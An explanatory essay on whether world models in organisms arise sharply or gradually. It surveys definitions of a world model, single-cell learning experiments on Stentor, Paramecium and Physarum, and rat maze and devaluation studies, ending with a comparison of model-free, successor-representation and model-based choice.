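# Is the step from simple adaptive systems to agents with world models sharp or gradual?

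## What a world model is, and what "sharp" and "gradual" could mean

A simple adaptive system adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings by a fixed rule. A thermostat is one, and the usual living example is a bacterium in a food gradient. When sugar spreads from a crumb in still water, its concentration falls with distance, and bacteria such as *Escherichia coli* drift towards the crumb and gather round it. Biologists call this chemotaxis, which means movement guided by the concentration of a chemical. Each cell compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago, and changes direction less often while the concentration is rising. The cell doesn't need to hold information about where the crumb is or what is behind it.

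A rat that has explored a maze and found food in one corner can get back there from elsewhere in the maze, along a route that has never before led it to food. If the experimenter closes the usual path, the rat may take another one at once instead of learning it by trial and error. Many psychologists explain this by saying that the rat has a world model, meaning information inside a system from which one could predict the outcomes of its possible actions. On this account, information in the rat's brain specifies where a left turn would lead, even if the rat never turns left.

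The bacterium and the rat might differ in kind, with one having something the other lacks, or only in degree, with one having more of it. Schwitzgebel (2023) notes in *Borderline consciousness* that one class of theories counts an animal as conscious if it has certain general cognitive capacities, such as flexible learning. Many people also think that only conscious beings have moral standing. If the capacity to model the world starts at a sharp threshold, the class of beings that might have minds or moral standing may have a sharp boundary too. If the capacity fades out gradually, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether some animals have minds or moral standing.

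Part of the disagreement is about what "world model," "sharp" and "gradual" mean. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of artificial intelligence research, says that papers report strong progress under one interpretation of "world model" but cannot be compared under another. Biologists and philosophers have the same problem with the term.

### Four senses of having a model

In the structural sense, a system has a model if its inner states mirror the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define this precisely for artificial neural networks. A network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, turns its internal activity into a simplified image of the world. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose internal activity can be translated into its position on a floor plan. They deliberately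 leave out actions, so a network that tracks the current state of the world qualifies even if it cannot simulate what would happen next. If an equally simple function could read the same image off the raw input, they don't count the network as having learned it. They also don't infer a model from good performance, since a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences.

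The ascribed sense brings in an observer. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, let the observer assign to each inner state *x* a set of situations ψ(*x*), read as the situations that the system takes to be possible. The assignment is consistent if the sets change as a careful reasoner's beliefs would:

$$\text{update}(\psi(x), r(x), s) \subseteq \psi(u(x,s))$$

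Here *r*(*x*) is the action the system takes in state *x*, *s* is the sensor reading that follows, and *u*(*x*,*s*) is the next inner state. The left side contains every situation the reasoner could not yet rule out. The new set may be larger, because the system may forget, but it must include all of those situations. Even a doorstop passes this test, with a single inner state and a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. Their example of the other extreme is a detective whose inner state changes with every clue. They hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, although the regularities that make this interpretation possible are real.

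In the recoverable sense, a system has a world model if one can compute the model from the system's policy alone. The policy is the rule that gives the system's action for each situation, and for each goal if it has several. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment by the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and defines a world model as any estimate of these probabilities whose error stays below some bound. One way to recover such an estimate is to give the agent a series of either-or goals and record which alternative it pursues. Richens and colleagues prove that this works for any agent competent enough at a wide range of multi-step goals. They note that the result shows the information is in the policy but leaves open whether the agent plans with it.

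The deliberative sense requires planning, in which the system uses a model to compare actions before it acts. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recounts that in 1943 he described intelligence as building an inner surrogate that can run ahead of reality. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) makes planning a condition of agency and illustrates it with someone choosing between walking to campus and taking the bus. She imagines each option and scores it. If rain is 80% likely, a soaking counts −10 and exercise counts +5, then walking scores −3, and she takes the bus if it scores better.

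Adlam and colleagues argue that, to produce the same choices, a table of stored responses would need an entry for every combination of weather, timetable and purpose, which no realistic agent could store. Because this argument is about resources, it makes the table implausible for a rat in a changing environment, but the table remains plausible for a creature with few options in a simple one.

A thermostat shows how the four senses differ. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) considers one that turns the heating on a degree below the set temperature and off a degree above it. He ascribes to it exactly three beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no belief about whether the heat is on. The ascription meets his criteria because the beliefs are consistent, they arise from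 observation, and the device acts on them in line with its goal. So the thermostat has a model in the ascribed sense, though McCarthy concedes that describing it this way adds only modestly to our understanding.

Whether a thermostat has a model in the structural sense depends on how strictly that sense is applied. Its three conditions crudely mirror the room's temperature, but the sensor already supplies that temperature in simple form, so this is the trivial case by the standard that Li and colleagues set for networks. Almost nothing about the thermostat's surroundings can be recovered from its switching rule. The same rule would work in a draughty barn and in a sealed flat, so nobody could use it to work out how fast either one warms up. At most, someone who knew that the thermostat worked could infer that the heater heats. The thermostat also compares no alternatives. "Does a thermostat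 have a model?" can therefore be correctly answered yes or no, depending on what is meant by a model, and two people can give different answers while agreeing about how thermostats work.

The ascribed sense still has some use. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that one may treat a thermostat as having beliefs and wants, gives the example of an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism already explains every case, so ascribing beliefs to it unifies nothing more. How useful it is to ascribe beliefs to the bacterium depends on how many mechanisms produce its food-seeking.

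### Four meanings of "sharp"

Philosophers usually call a distinction sharp if it has no borderline cases, meaning cases where a term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Schwitzgebel's example is the property of being exactly four. A three followed by any finite number of nines after the decimal point is still not four. Baldness does have borderline cases, since nobody can point to the hair whose loss makes a man bald. The standard is very demanding, and Schwitzgebel thinks few borders in nature meet it.

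An engineer is more likely to have in mind a component that one system has and another lacks. A robot vacuum cleaner that just turns when it hits an obstacle lacks the memory of one that tracks where it has been, and a technician could find the difference by taking them apart. This meaning is the closest to a difference in kind. The boundary may still be blurry, because components have borderline cases too. Most animals clearly have a brain or clearly don't, but what counts as a brain is a matter of degree.

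Whether the line between applying a stored rule and modelling alternatives is sharp can depend on the physics. Adlam and colleagues accept that the difference is a matter of degree in ordinary systems, but argue that it is sharp in a system that runs purely on quantum states. Comparing two actions requires two copies of the same information, whereas a single calculation requires no copying, and quantum theory forbids the perfect copying of an unknown state. Rats are not purely quantum systems, but the argument suggests looking in them for some means of running the same information through more than one possible action.

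A third meaning comes from physics: a threshold, at which a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. Water changes little as it cools, then freezes. A threshold requires no new component, since ice and water consist of the same molecules. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, allows that something like this could in principle have happened in the evolution of experience. A threshold can also have intermediate states. On one prominent theory of consciousness, information becomes conscious when it is available across the brain, and it may spread abruptly once it passes some threshold, but Schwitzgebel points out that measured brain activity sometimes falls between the two standard patterns.

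Evolutionary biologists use the word in yet another way. They are concerned with evolvability, the range of new traits that a lineage can readily evolve from its present state, and a major transition is a change in organisation that alters what can evolve afterwards. *Cognition spaces* (2026) describes a candidate in which information processing became largely decoupled from genetic change, so that an animal could adapt within its own lifetime. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) distinguish systems confined to a fixed space of rules from systems that can rebuild the constraints on which new functions depend, and they prefer this distinction to the one between simple and complex. A transition of this sort may still divide what came before from what came after, even if it takes millions of years and has borderline cases throughout.

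These meanings call for different evidence. A series of intermediate species is evidence against a boundary with no borderline cases, but it has almost no bearing on evolvability. To study evolvability, one would have to compare what the descendants of different lineages went on to evolve. To find a threshold, an experimenter would vary one condition in small steps and watch for a jump.

### One scale or several

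Gradual change may run along a single scale. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes roughly such a scale, in which internal models span a continuum and successive evolutionary transitions expand their structure and depth. The roundworm *C. elegans* is near the simple end. Its model mostly prescribes preset switches between ways of moving, with a few simple decision points. More complex animals have models that predict detailed sequences of events. On this scale, the bacterium would sit below the rat, and any two organisms could be compared by how much of a model each has.

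Some of this continuity comes from how broadly the paper uses the word "model". It includes models that are merely implicit or "embodied", but a set of preset switches between movements need not be a model in the deliberative sense. Someone who reserves the term for systems that compare actions could accept every fact about the worm and still see a gap between it and those systems.

The alternative is gradual change along several independent dimensions. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) distinguish five dimensions of consciousness, including perceptual richness and evaluative richness, and conclude that no single scale ranks species as more or less conscious. Godfrey-Smith likewise says that experience may come in degrees, as height does, but adds that, unlike height, it may not be measurable by a single number. For agency, López-Díaz and Gershenson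 propose a partial order. They start from a full description of a self-maintaining organisation and delete relations from it. One organisation ranks above another if it keeps every relation the other keeps and at least one more. If each keeps a relation that the other has lost, the two cannot be ranked against each other.

World models could easily be like that. A model can cover more or less of the surroundings, predict more or less far ahead, and serve one goal or many. An animal with an accurate map of a small territory and no foresight beyond the next step doesn't rank above or below one with a vague map and long foresight. There could also be a threshold on one dimension and smooth variation on the rest, and then we would have to ask whether the step is sharp or gradual for each dimension separately.

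### What a continuous history proves

The most familiar argument that the step is gradual starts from evolution. Godfrey-Smith writes that sensing, nervous systems and behaviour evolved slowly, and that complex new traits do not appear all at once. An unbroken line of parents and offspring connects the rat to single-celled ancestors, and each generation differed only slightly from the one before. The conclusion is that the rat differs from a single cell only in degree.

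The conclusion does not follow, because a small change can have a large effect. If someone lays wire across a gap in a lamp's circuit a millimetre at a time, the lamp lights only when the last millimetre closes the gap. Similarly, a series of small changes in a brain might end by connecting a memory for places to the system that selects movements, which until then had worked without it. Even where no single step stands out, the end of a series can have something that the beginning lacked entirely, and not just more of what was already there. Flying animals, for example, evolved in small steps from animals that could not fly.

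The history rules out a complete world model arriving in one generation. It also implies that intermediate forms once existed, but not that any survive. Godfrey-Smith notes that ancestral forms need not be much like anything alive now, so a gap between living species is poor evidence of a leap. He also points out that height comes in degrees, but this doesn't make a lot of extra people tall. By the same reasoning, world models could have originated gradually and still be recent, rare and absent from bacteria.

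The opposite mistake is to think that borderline cases abolish a distinction. Dusk has no first second, but noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night. Schwitzgebel describes baldness as a categorical property with a graded basis, because most people clearly are or are not bald even though the number of hairs varies smoothly. He defends the same view of consciousness against philosophers who find a half-present experience inconceivable. The view meets less resistance when applied to world models, since it is easy to imagine a robot whose map covers half the flat and gets some of the doors wrong. A biologist who found that the roundworm was a borderline case between the bacterium and the rat would still have to find out whether the rat has something that the bacterium lacks.

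## Whether single cells only react or also learn, from the 1880s

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals is one of degree and not of kind. During the 1880s George Romanes extended the claim to simpler animals, often relying on anecdotes about clever animals. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan thought Romanes was too generous to animals. In 1894 he set out a rule, which psychologists call Morgan's canon, against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will explain it. He later added that the rule allows the higher faculty where there is independent evidence for it.

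One can accept both Darwin's claim and Morgan's rule, because the claim is about what minds are like and the rule is about what an observer may infer. Single cells are a hard case for someone who accepts both. Expecting continuity is a reason to look for traces of learning in them, but following Morgan means first trying to explain anything found as a reflex or as chemistry.

### Forced movement or trial and error

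From the late 1880s the physiologist Jacques Loeb explained the movements of simple organisms as tropisms. Botanists used the word for movements such as a leaf turning until light falls evenly on it. Loeb thought light, gravity, an electric current or a chemical could steer an animal in the same way. If the stimulus acts more strongly on one side of the body, the animal turns until the stimulus acts equally on both sides, then moves towards the source or away from it. On this theory the stimulus forces the movement, and memory has no role.

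The zoologist Herbert Jennings replied in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906) that many cells don't steer like this. *Paramecium*, a slipper-shaped cell, swims by beating the tiny hairs (cilia) that cover it. When it meets an irritant, it backs off, turns towards the same side of its body wherever the irritant lies, and swims forward again, repeating this until it gets clear. Jennings saw this as trial and error. *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution* (Money, 2026) quotes his view that people would readily credit an amoeba with hunger and desire if it were as large as a dog. Morgan had written his rule to curb that readiness, so it mattered whether Jennings could show that a cell's behaviour changes with experience.

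Jennings's best evidence came from *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped pond cell that anchors itself by its narrow end and uses its cilia to draw food into its wide end. He released a steady stream of carmine, a red powder, over the wide end. At first the cell went on feeding. Then it bent to one side, several times if necessary. If the powder still reached it, it briefly reversed its cilia, which pushed the grains away. Next it contracted and stayed down for a while. When it stretched out and met the powder again, it contracted at once, without bending first. Finally it tore itself loose and swam off.

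A reflex that joins one stimulus to one response cannot produce this series, because the powder stays the same while the response changes. Something inside the cell must have changed. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) report in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* that Jennings took pains to rule out fatigue. The order of the responses is also evidence against fatigue, because the cell does more as the series goes on, when a tiring cell should do less. Jennings concluded that the cell "reacts in a more effective way than before".

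But a simpler explanation than learning is that some chemical builds up in the cell while the irritation lasts, and each level of the chemical triggers a different response. The cell's past would then affect what it does, but the rule connecting levels to responses would never change. *Stentor* would still meet the definition of a simple adaptive system, because its readiness to respond would have changed without it associating the powder with anything or predicting anything.

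In the 1960s two psychologists, Reynierse and Walsh, reported that they could not reproduce the series, and most experts stopped believing in it. They had used the wrong species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which swims more. In 2019 Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena repeated the experiment on *S. roeseli*, filming cells under a microscope while releasing tiny plastic beads beside them. Individual cells varied a good deal, but the team confirmed the order: bending, changing the beat of the cilia, contracting, detaching. The biologist Wallace Marshall, interviewed about the result in Williams's *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions*, said that a single cell can have several possible responses and choose among them in a defined order.

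Dexter and colleagues also found that whether a cell contracted or detached was like the toss of a fair coin. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the build-up explanation, which predicts that detachment follows a fairly regular number of contractions. It doesn't make the behaviour any more like planning either, because if the tosses are independent, the cell at that stage keeps no count of how often contraction has already failed.

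### Learning to ignore a tap

*Stentor coeruleus* is well suited to studying habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated harmless stimulus. The cell contracts when jolted, which protects it from predators but interrupts feeding. After repeated taps of the same strength it stops contracting, but it still responds to stronger taps, so it is not simply worn out.

In 2026 a Harvard team measured this on an unusually large scale for *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*. A small piston tapped dishes of anchored cells from below 60 times, at intervals of one, two or three minutes. After one to five hours of rest, the cells received 60 more taps. With 100 cells in each of 12 conditions, the team scored 144,000 responses. When the taps came a minute apart, a cell's chance of contracting halved after about 11 taps. After an hour's rest, it took 36% fewer taps to halve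 again.

The simplest model of habituation is a leaky store. Each tap adds to an inner quantity *x*, which drains away between taps:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u(t) - \frac{x}{\tau}$$

Here *u* is the input from the taps and τ sets how slowly the store drains. The higher *x* is, the less likely the cell is to contract. This model might also seem to explain the faster relearning, since the second series may begin before the store has fully drained. One reviewer of the Harvard work had suspected that this explained similar results from his own laboratory.

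The team found a way to test whether *x* is the only memory. If it is, cells with the same chance of contracting have the same *x*, and further taps must lower that chance at the same rate in both series. The rates differed in all 12 conditions, which persuaded the reviewer. Recovery was also evidence against a single store. A single store should fill higher under rapid tapping and take longer to recover, but after an hour's rest, cells tapped every minute had regained 70% of their responsiveness, while cells tapped every three minutes had regained only 33%. The team infers a second, slower store that the first one fills. PRBB's *Single cells are capable of learning* describes computer models of habituation that also rely on two stores running at different speeds.

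In the Harvard data, the average response falls smoothly from tap to tap, but a typical cell stays responsive for some time and then loses its response over a few taps. The average is smooth because the cells drop at different times, with 95% of them passing the halfway point between the 3rd tap and the 27th. When taps came two or three minutes apart, single cells changed more gradually. So the same kind of learning can look abrupt or gradual depending on the timing of the taps and on whether one measures single cells or populations.

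Researchers are beginning to learn what the stores are made of. Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, gave cells drugs that block the making of new proteins. In animals such drugs impair lasting memories, but *Stentor* habituated faster. Gadye, in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, explains that the cell seems to alter proteins it already has, using calcium and CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons also use to form memories. The team's university, UCSF (2026), suggested in a statement that learning may be a fundamental feature of life. The shared molecules are good evidence that neurons inherited old parts, and Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, say the same of most nerve-cell machinery. The molecules are weaker evidence of a shared capacity, because the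 same enzyme can do different work in a different arrangement. Two leaky stores explain the cell's altered sensitivity to taps, but neither holds any information about what usually follows a tap.

The slime mould *Physarum*, a single giant cell with many nuclei, also habituates. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes how it learns to cross chemicals it first avoids, and can pass this tolerance to another cell by fusing with it. The transfer would be easier to explain if the memory were a substance, and one candidate is sodium that the cell has absorbed.

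### Does any cell connect two events?

Ivan Pavlov's dogs are the standard example of associative learning. A sound that at first means nothing to the dog regularly comes before food, and eventually the dog salivates at the sound alone. To show associative learning in a single cell, an experimenter has to rule out two simpler explanations. The food or shock may make the cell more responsive to everything, which psychologists call sensitisation, or the training may have changed the water around the cell instead of the cell itself.

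Around 1950, Beatrice Gelber, a graduate student at Indiana University, began training *Paramecium* to come to a wire. She repeatedly dipped the wire into the culture, coating it on every third dip with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats. After training, more cells clung to the clean wire than before. Cells that had met only the clean wire showed no such change. In later work, the effect lasted up to 12 hours, but cells still showed it after three hours only if Gelber had spaced out the training.

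Gelber's critics thought that the bacteria explained her result. Donald Jensen found many bacteria near the wire after training and argued that the cells were gathering where the food was. Katz and Deterline reproduced her result, but the response disappeared when they stirred the dish vigorously before another test. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* accepts that leftover bacteria are the likely explanation. It adds that an early report of *Stentor* learning to contract in response to light, after the light was paired with shocks, lacked a control group that received only shocks.

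Gershman and colleagues defend Gelber by arguing that stirring spreads food through the dish, so the wire no longer marks where the food is. Animals also stop responding to a signal once food is just as common without it. But one stir seems unlikely to undo training that took many dips. The psychologist James McConnell had a simpler objection to the stirring test, that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze after being shaken. Leftover bacteria also don't easily explain why Gelber's cells did not approach the wire in the dark, where a trail of bacteria should have attracted them just as well. Darkness might, however, make *Paramecium* less active in general. A cleaner test would be to move trained cells into fresh water and give them a new wire.

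In a 1979 experiment by Hennessey and colleagues, *Paramecium* learned to avoid a vibration paired with electric shock. This experiment does not have the problem of leftover food. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* objects that it did not rule out sensitisation by the shocks. But Gershman and colleagues note that cells in the experiment that received vibration and shock at unrelated times did not learn. Sensitisation should have affected those cells too, so the objection seems to fail. This experiment is the better evidence for an association among the older results on *Paramecium*.

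*Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that used an electric field as the signal and a chemical attractant as the reward. *Amoeba proteus* normally crawls towards the negative electrode. After the team had placed the attractant on the positive side while the field was on, most cells crawled towards the positive side even when the field was applied without the attractant, and they did so for 44 minutes on average. If this change requires exposure to the field and the attractant together, the cells have associated the two in the behavioural sense. But a lasting reversal of the cell's response to the field would be enough to produce the result, and that could happen without the cell expecting the attractant.

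The newest claim concerns *Stentor coeruleus*. In 2026 Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman gave cells a weak tap, then a strong one a second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the cells contracted readily at the weak tap after about ten pairs, but this response then faded as the pairs continued. The contraction came before the strong tap, so it may be a prediction as well as an association. Sensitisation could also explain it, because every weak tap after the first arrives only 44 seconds after a strong one. The crucial comparison is with cells that receive the same taps, but with the weak and strong ones at unrelated times. If those cells contract just as readily at the weak tap, the pairing did not cause the change.

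A negative result in flatworms, which have brains, gives some reason for caution. McConnell had reported conditioning in flatworms, and *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* describes attempts to obtain it with both historical and modern methods. In one test, 18 worms received weak ultraviolet light followed by shock, and their responses to the light did not increase over five blocks of training. This failure doesn't disprove conditioning in *Paramecium*, just as experiments on the wrong species of *Stentor* didn't disprove Jennings's findings, but it shows how hard such effects can be to reproduce. *Self-organization, Memory and Learning* (2025) describes learning in cells as still under debate.

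Nothing in chemistry prevents a single cell from learning associations. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* points out that networks of reacting molecules can in principle carry out the same computations as networks of neurons. Only experiments can show whether any living cell has evolved such a network for learning associations, and the case that one has is currently reasonable but not secure.

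### Keeping time

Only one well-known result in cells looks like prediction without any pairing of stimuli. In 2008 Saigusa and colleagues exposed the slime mould *Physarum* to three short spells of cold, dry air at regular intervals, and it slowed down each time. They then kept conditions favourable, but many of the moulds still slowed down when a fourth spell was due.

Saigusa and colleagues explained this with oscillators, processes in the cell that repeat at their own rates. Regular shocks synchronise the oscillators whose rhythm matches the interval, and these line up again when the next shock is due. This rhythm carries information about the future, so it seems fair to say that the mould predicts something. But the rhythm is just continuing after the shocks stop, as a child's swing keeps moving after the last push. The mould's movements don't affect when the cold arrives, and it has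 no information about what would happen if it moved elsewhere.

Timing matters in human cells too. Kukushkin and colleagues (2024) engineered two lines of cultured cells to make a glowing protein when they switched on a gene control that neurons use in forming memories. They then gave the cells pulses of a chemical that activates the signals leading to that control. Four spaced pulses produced a stronger and longer-lasting glow than one continuous pulse, much as people remember more from several short lessons than from one long one. The glow is a lasting change in activity, but the experiment did not test association, because the pulses were not paired with anything. Slow chemical steps that need time to reset can explain the advantage of spacing. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits for this spacing effect, habituation and sensitisation.

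### What a learning cell would know

If Gelber's cells did learn to approach the wire, training might have only strengthened a link between the wire and swimming towards it. Or it might have stored the information that food comes with the wire, so that the cell approaches because it needs food. Only in the second case would the cell hold information about an outcome. An experimenter could distinguish the two by making the bacteria harmful after training, away from any wire. At the next test, a cell with only the link would still approach the wire, while a cell that used information about food should hesitate the first time. Gelber's experiments could not distinguish these cases, and neither could ordinary conditioning in a dog.

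Even a positive result would show only a very small model. A trained cell's behaviour would reveal one fact about its past surroundings, that wire and food went together, while the behaviour of a rat that finds new routes reveals how a large number of places connect. The difference might be one of degree, or the cell might be unable to combine stored facts, in which case storing more of them would never let it find a new route.

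Learning is also a poor marker for the start of world models because each can occur without the other. *Stentor* learns to ignore taps without storing what follows them. Information about what follows what can also be inherited rather than learned. For example, the genes of the gut bacterium *E. coli* respond to warmth almost as they do to a drop in oxygen, and these two changes go together when it enters a host. If association does occur in single cells, it is older than nervous systems. The ability to combine separately learned facts in a new action could still have begun much later and more sharply.

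## Habits, inner maps and planning in animals, from 1930

Rats raise the same problem as Gelber's *Paramecium*. A trained rat might have stored only a link between a junction and a turn, or it might have stored what lies beyond the turn. In the 1920s many American psychologists preferred the first explanation. Edward Thorndike's law of effect held that a reward strengthens whatever response came before it, so a rat that runs a maze well would be performing a chain of strengthened responses. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, the favourite comparison was a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing lines.

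### Learning a maze without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment in which three groups of hungry rats ran a maze once a day. Doors and curtains blocked the view, so a rat couldn't see a dead end until it had gone in. One group found food at the end every day, and another never did. The third group found food only from day 11 onwards.

All three groups began with about 30 wrong turns per run. By day 11, according to the textbook page *Psych in Real Life*, the regularly fed rats made about 8, and the other two groups about 16. The third group found food only at the end of that day's run, so they didn't know about it while running. The next day they made about 5 wrong turns, as few as the regularly fed rats, while the rats that never found food still made 16.

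Ormrod (2008) explains in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* that if rats learned only through reward, the third group should have begun to improve on day 12 at the pace of the first group's early days. The first group had needed about six days to get from 16 wrong turns to 5. It is hard to see how one meal could produce the same improvement by strengthening responses, because the rats made about 16 wrong turns on the run before it, and the meal should have strengthened those too. Tolman concluded that the rats had already learned the layout and that the food gave them a reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

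The experiment doesn't prove that rats learn without any reward. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006), a review of 48 introductory textbooks, lists that claim among their persistent errors, along with the claim that only a map in the head could explain the result. The unfed rats improved too, from about 30 wrong turns to 16, so getting out of the maze may have been rewarding. They may have had weak preferences for the right turns, which the prospect of food then strengthened. But this explanation doesn't fit the simple switchboard, because food at the end of the maze would have to affect turns near the start that had never led to food.

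### Craik's small-scale model

Tolman's experiments suggested that rats store more than responses, but did not show how a brain could use what it stores. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that the brain works like a calculating machine. He divided prediction into three steps, in which a person translates events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into events. An engineer can do this on paper to find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building it.

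Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine made of pulleys and levers, added together oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rose and fell as the tide would. It looked nothing like the sea, but it fit Craik's definition of a model as any physical or chemical system whose parts are related in much the same way as those of the process it imitates. He suggested that patterns of nerve activity could form models of this kind too. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arose.

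The mention of possible actions matters a good deal here, because it means that Kelvin's machine and the slime mould have models by Craik's definition but not world models. Kelvin's machine predicted the tide, but its user could do nothing to change the tide, so the machine held no information about the outcomes of actions. The slime mould, which slows down when the next cold spell is due, is in much the same position and seems to use the same method of combining oscillations.

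Craik seems to have expected a gradual difference. He thought animals model the world "on a more restricted scale" than people, for instance by representing a danger before it comes. He found very few examples of modelling in lifeless nature. The nearest was a trickle of water that smooths a channel for the larger flow behind it. But he offered this as a hypothesis and conceded that the evidence from anatomy and nerve recordings was scanty.

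### Spoiling the reward

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported a cleaner behavioural test in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. Then, with the lever out of reach, they made one of the foods unpleasant by following it with an injection that causes nausea. Finally, they returned the lever but gave no food. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

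Withholding the food in the last stage is essential because rats that still got the spoiled food for pressing could learn by trial and error to stop. With the food withheld, pressing the lever had never had an unpleasant result, so a link between lever and pressing should have been as strong as before. Yet rats pressed less if the spoiled food was the one they had worked for than if it was the one they had got for free. They must have stored which food the lever produced and combined this with what they had since learned about that food. Gelber's experiments on *Paramecium* included no such test.

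The result depends on the amount of training. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned their food about 100 times pressed less after it was spoiled, but that rats with 500 rewarded presses kept pressing regardless. Psychologists call the flexible behaviour goal-directed and the inflexible behaviour a habit. The effect of overtraining is harder to produce in people, and in 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts.

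Brain damage can separate the two kinds of behaviour. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, summarise experiments on the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps to select actions. Rats with damage to its inner upper part no longer adjust when the reward loses its value, while rats with damage to its outer upper part go on adjusting even after overtraining. So a healthy rat seems to have machinery for both kinds of behaviour, and either can produce the same lever press.

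### Stored values and models

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan described the two kinds of behaviour as two ways of computing a choice. Model-free choice uses stored values of past actions. In a common version, the animal keeps a value *V* for each situation *s* and corrects it after every step:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next situation, γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and α sets the speed of learning. The error δ is positive if things turned out better than expected. Each correction reaches back only one step, so the effect of a reward spreads towards the start of a maze as the animal repeats the journey. A stored value is a single number, with no information about which reward is coming or by what route.

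Model-based choice predicts outcomes instead. The animal stores the probability *P* that an action leads from one situation to another and the reward *R* for each action, and works out the values when it has to choose:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

The formula is recursive, since the value of a situation depends on the values of those that may follow it. Calculating that value means following each possible action forward step by step, which takes a lot of computation as the number of steps grows.

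Daw and colleagues suggested that brains use both a model and stored values, and act on whichever gives the less uncertain estimate. A model makes good use of a few experiences, but errors can build up in its long calculations. Stored values need no such calculations, but take many experiences to become accurate. This would explain why overtraining produces habits. It also means that failing a devaluation test is poor evidence that an animal has no model, because a rat that has made 500 presses may have one and not be using it.

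### One maze, three methods

Dayan had already described an intermediate method in 1993, the successor representation. An animal that uses it stores how often it expects to visit each place in the future. If it starts at *s*, the expected visits to place *j* are

$$M(s,j) = E\Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}(s_t = j) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s \Big]$$

where the bold 1 counts as one whenever the animal is at *j* and as zero otherwise. To get the value of *s*, the animal multiplies the expected visits by the current rewards *R*(*j*) and adds up the results:

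$$V(s) = \sum_j M(s,j)\, R(j)$$

The same sum gives the value of a turn, if one counts the visits expected after taking it.

Suppose a rat can turn left into a corridor that ends at box X, which holds ten pellets, or right into a corridor that ends at box Y, which holds two. Let γ be 1, so that later pellets count in full. After enough runs, a rat with stored values has 10 for turning left and 2 for turning right. A rat with the successor representation expects one visit to X after a left turn and one to Y after a right turn, and it multiplies each by the number of pellets in the box to get 10 and 2. A rat with a full model has stored that left leads to one corridor, that this corridor leads to X, and that X holds ten pellets, and the same kind of facts about the right turn, so it also gets 10 and 2. All three rats turn left, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching them.

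Now the experimenter empties X and puts the rat straight into it, where it finds nothing. The rat has not made the left turn since, so its stored value for that turn is still 10, and a rat that relies on this value turns left. A rat that uses the successor representation still expects a left turn to lead to one visit to X, but it multiplies that visit by X's new value of zero, so it turns right. A rat with a full model also turns right.

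Next the experimenter refills X, retrains the rat, and then swaps the far ends of the corridors, so that the left one leads to Y and the right one to X. The rat then walks each corridor from the middle, but never starts from the junction. The stored value of turning left remains 10. The successor representation also fails here, because the rat has updated its expected visits from each corridor but not those from the junction, where it still expects a left turn to end at X. Only the full model, in which the rat stores each connection separately, gives 2 for left and 10 for right.

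| Method | At first (left, right) | After emptying X | After swapping the corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 10, 2: turns left | 10, 2: turns left (wrong) | 10, 2: turns left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 10, 2: turns left | 0, 2: turns right | 10, 2: turns left (wrong) |
| Full model | 10, 2: turns left | 0, 2: turns right | 2, 10: turns right |

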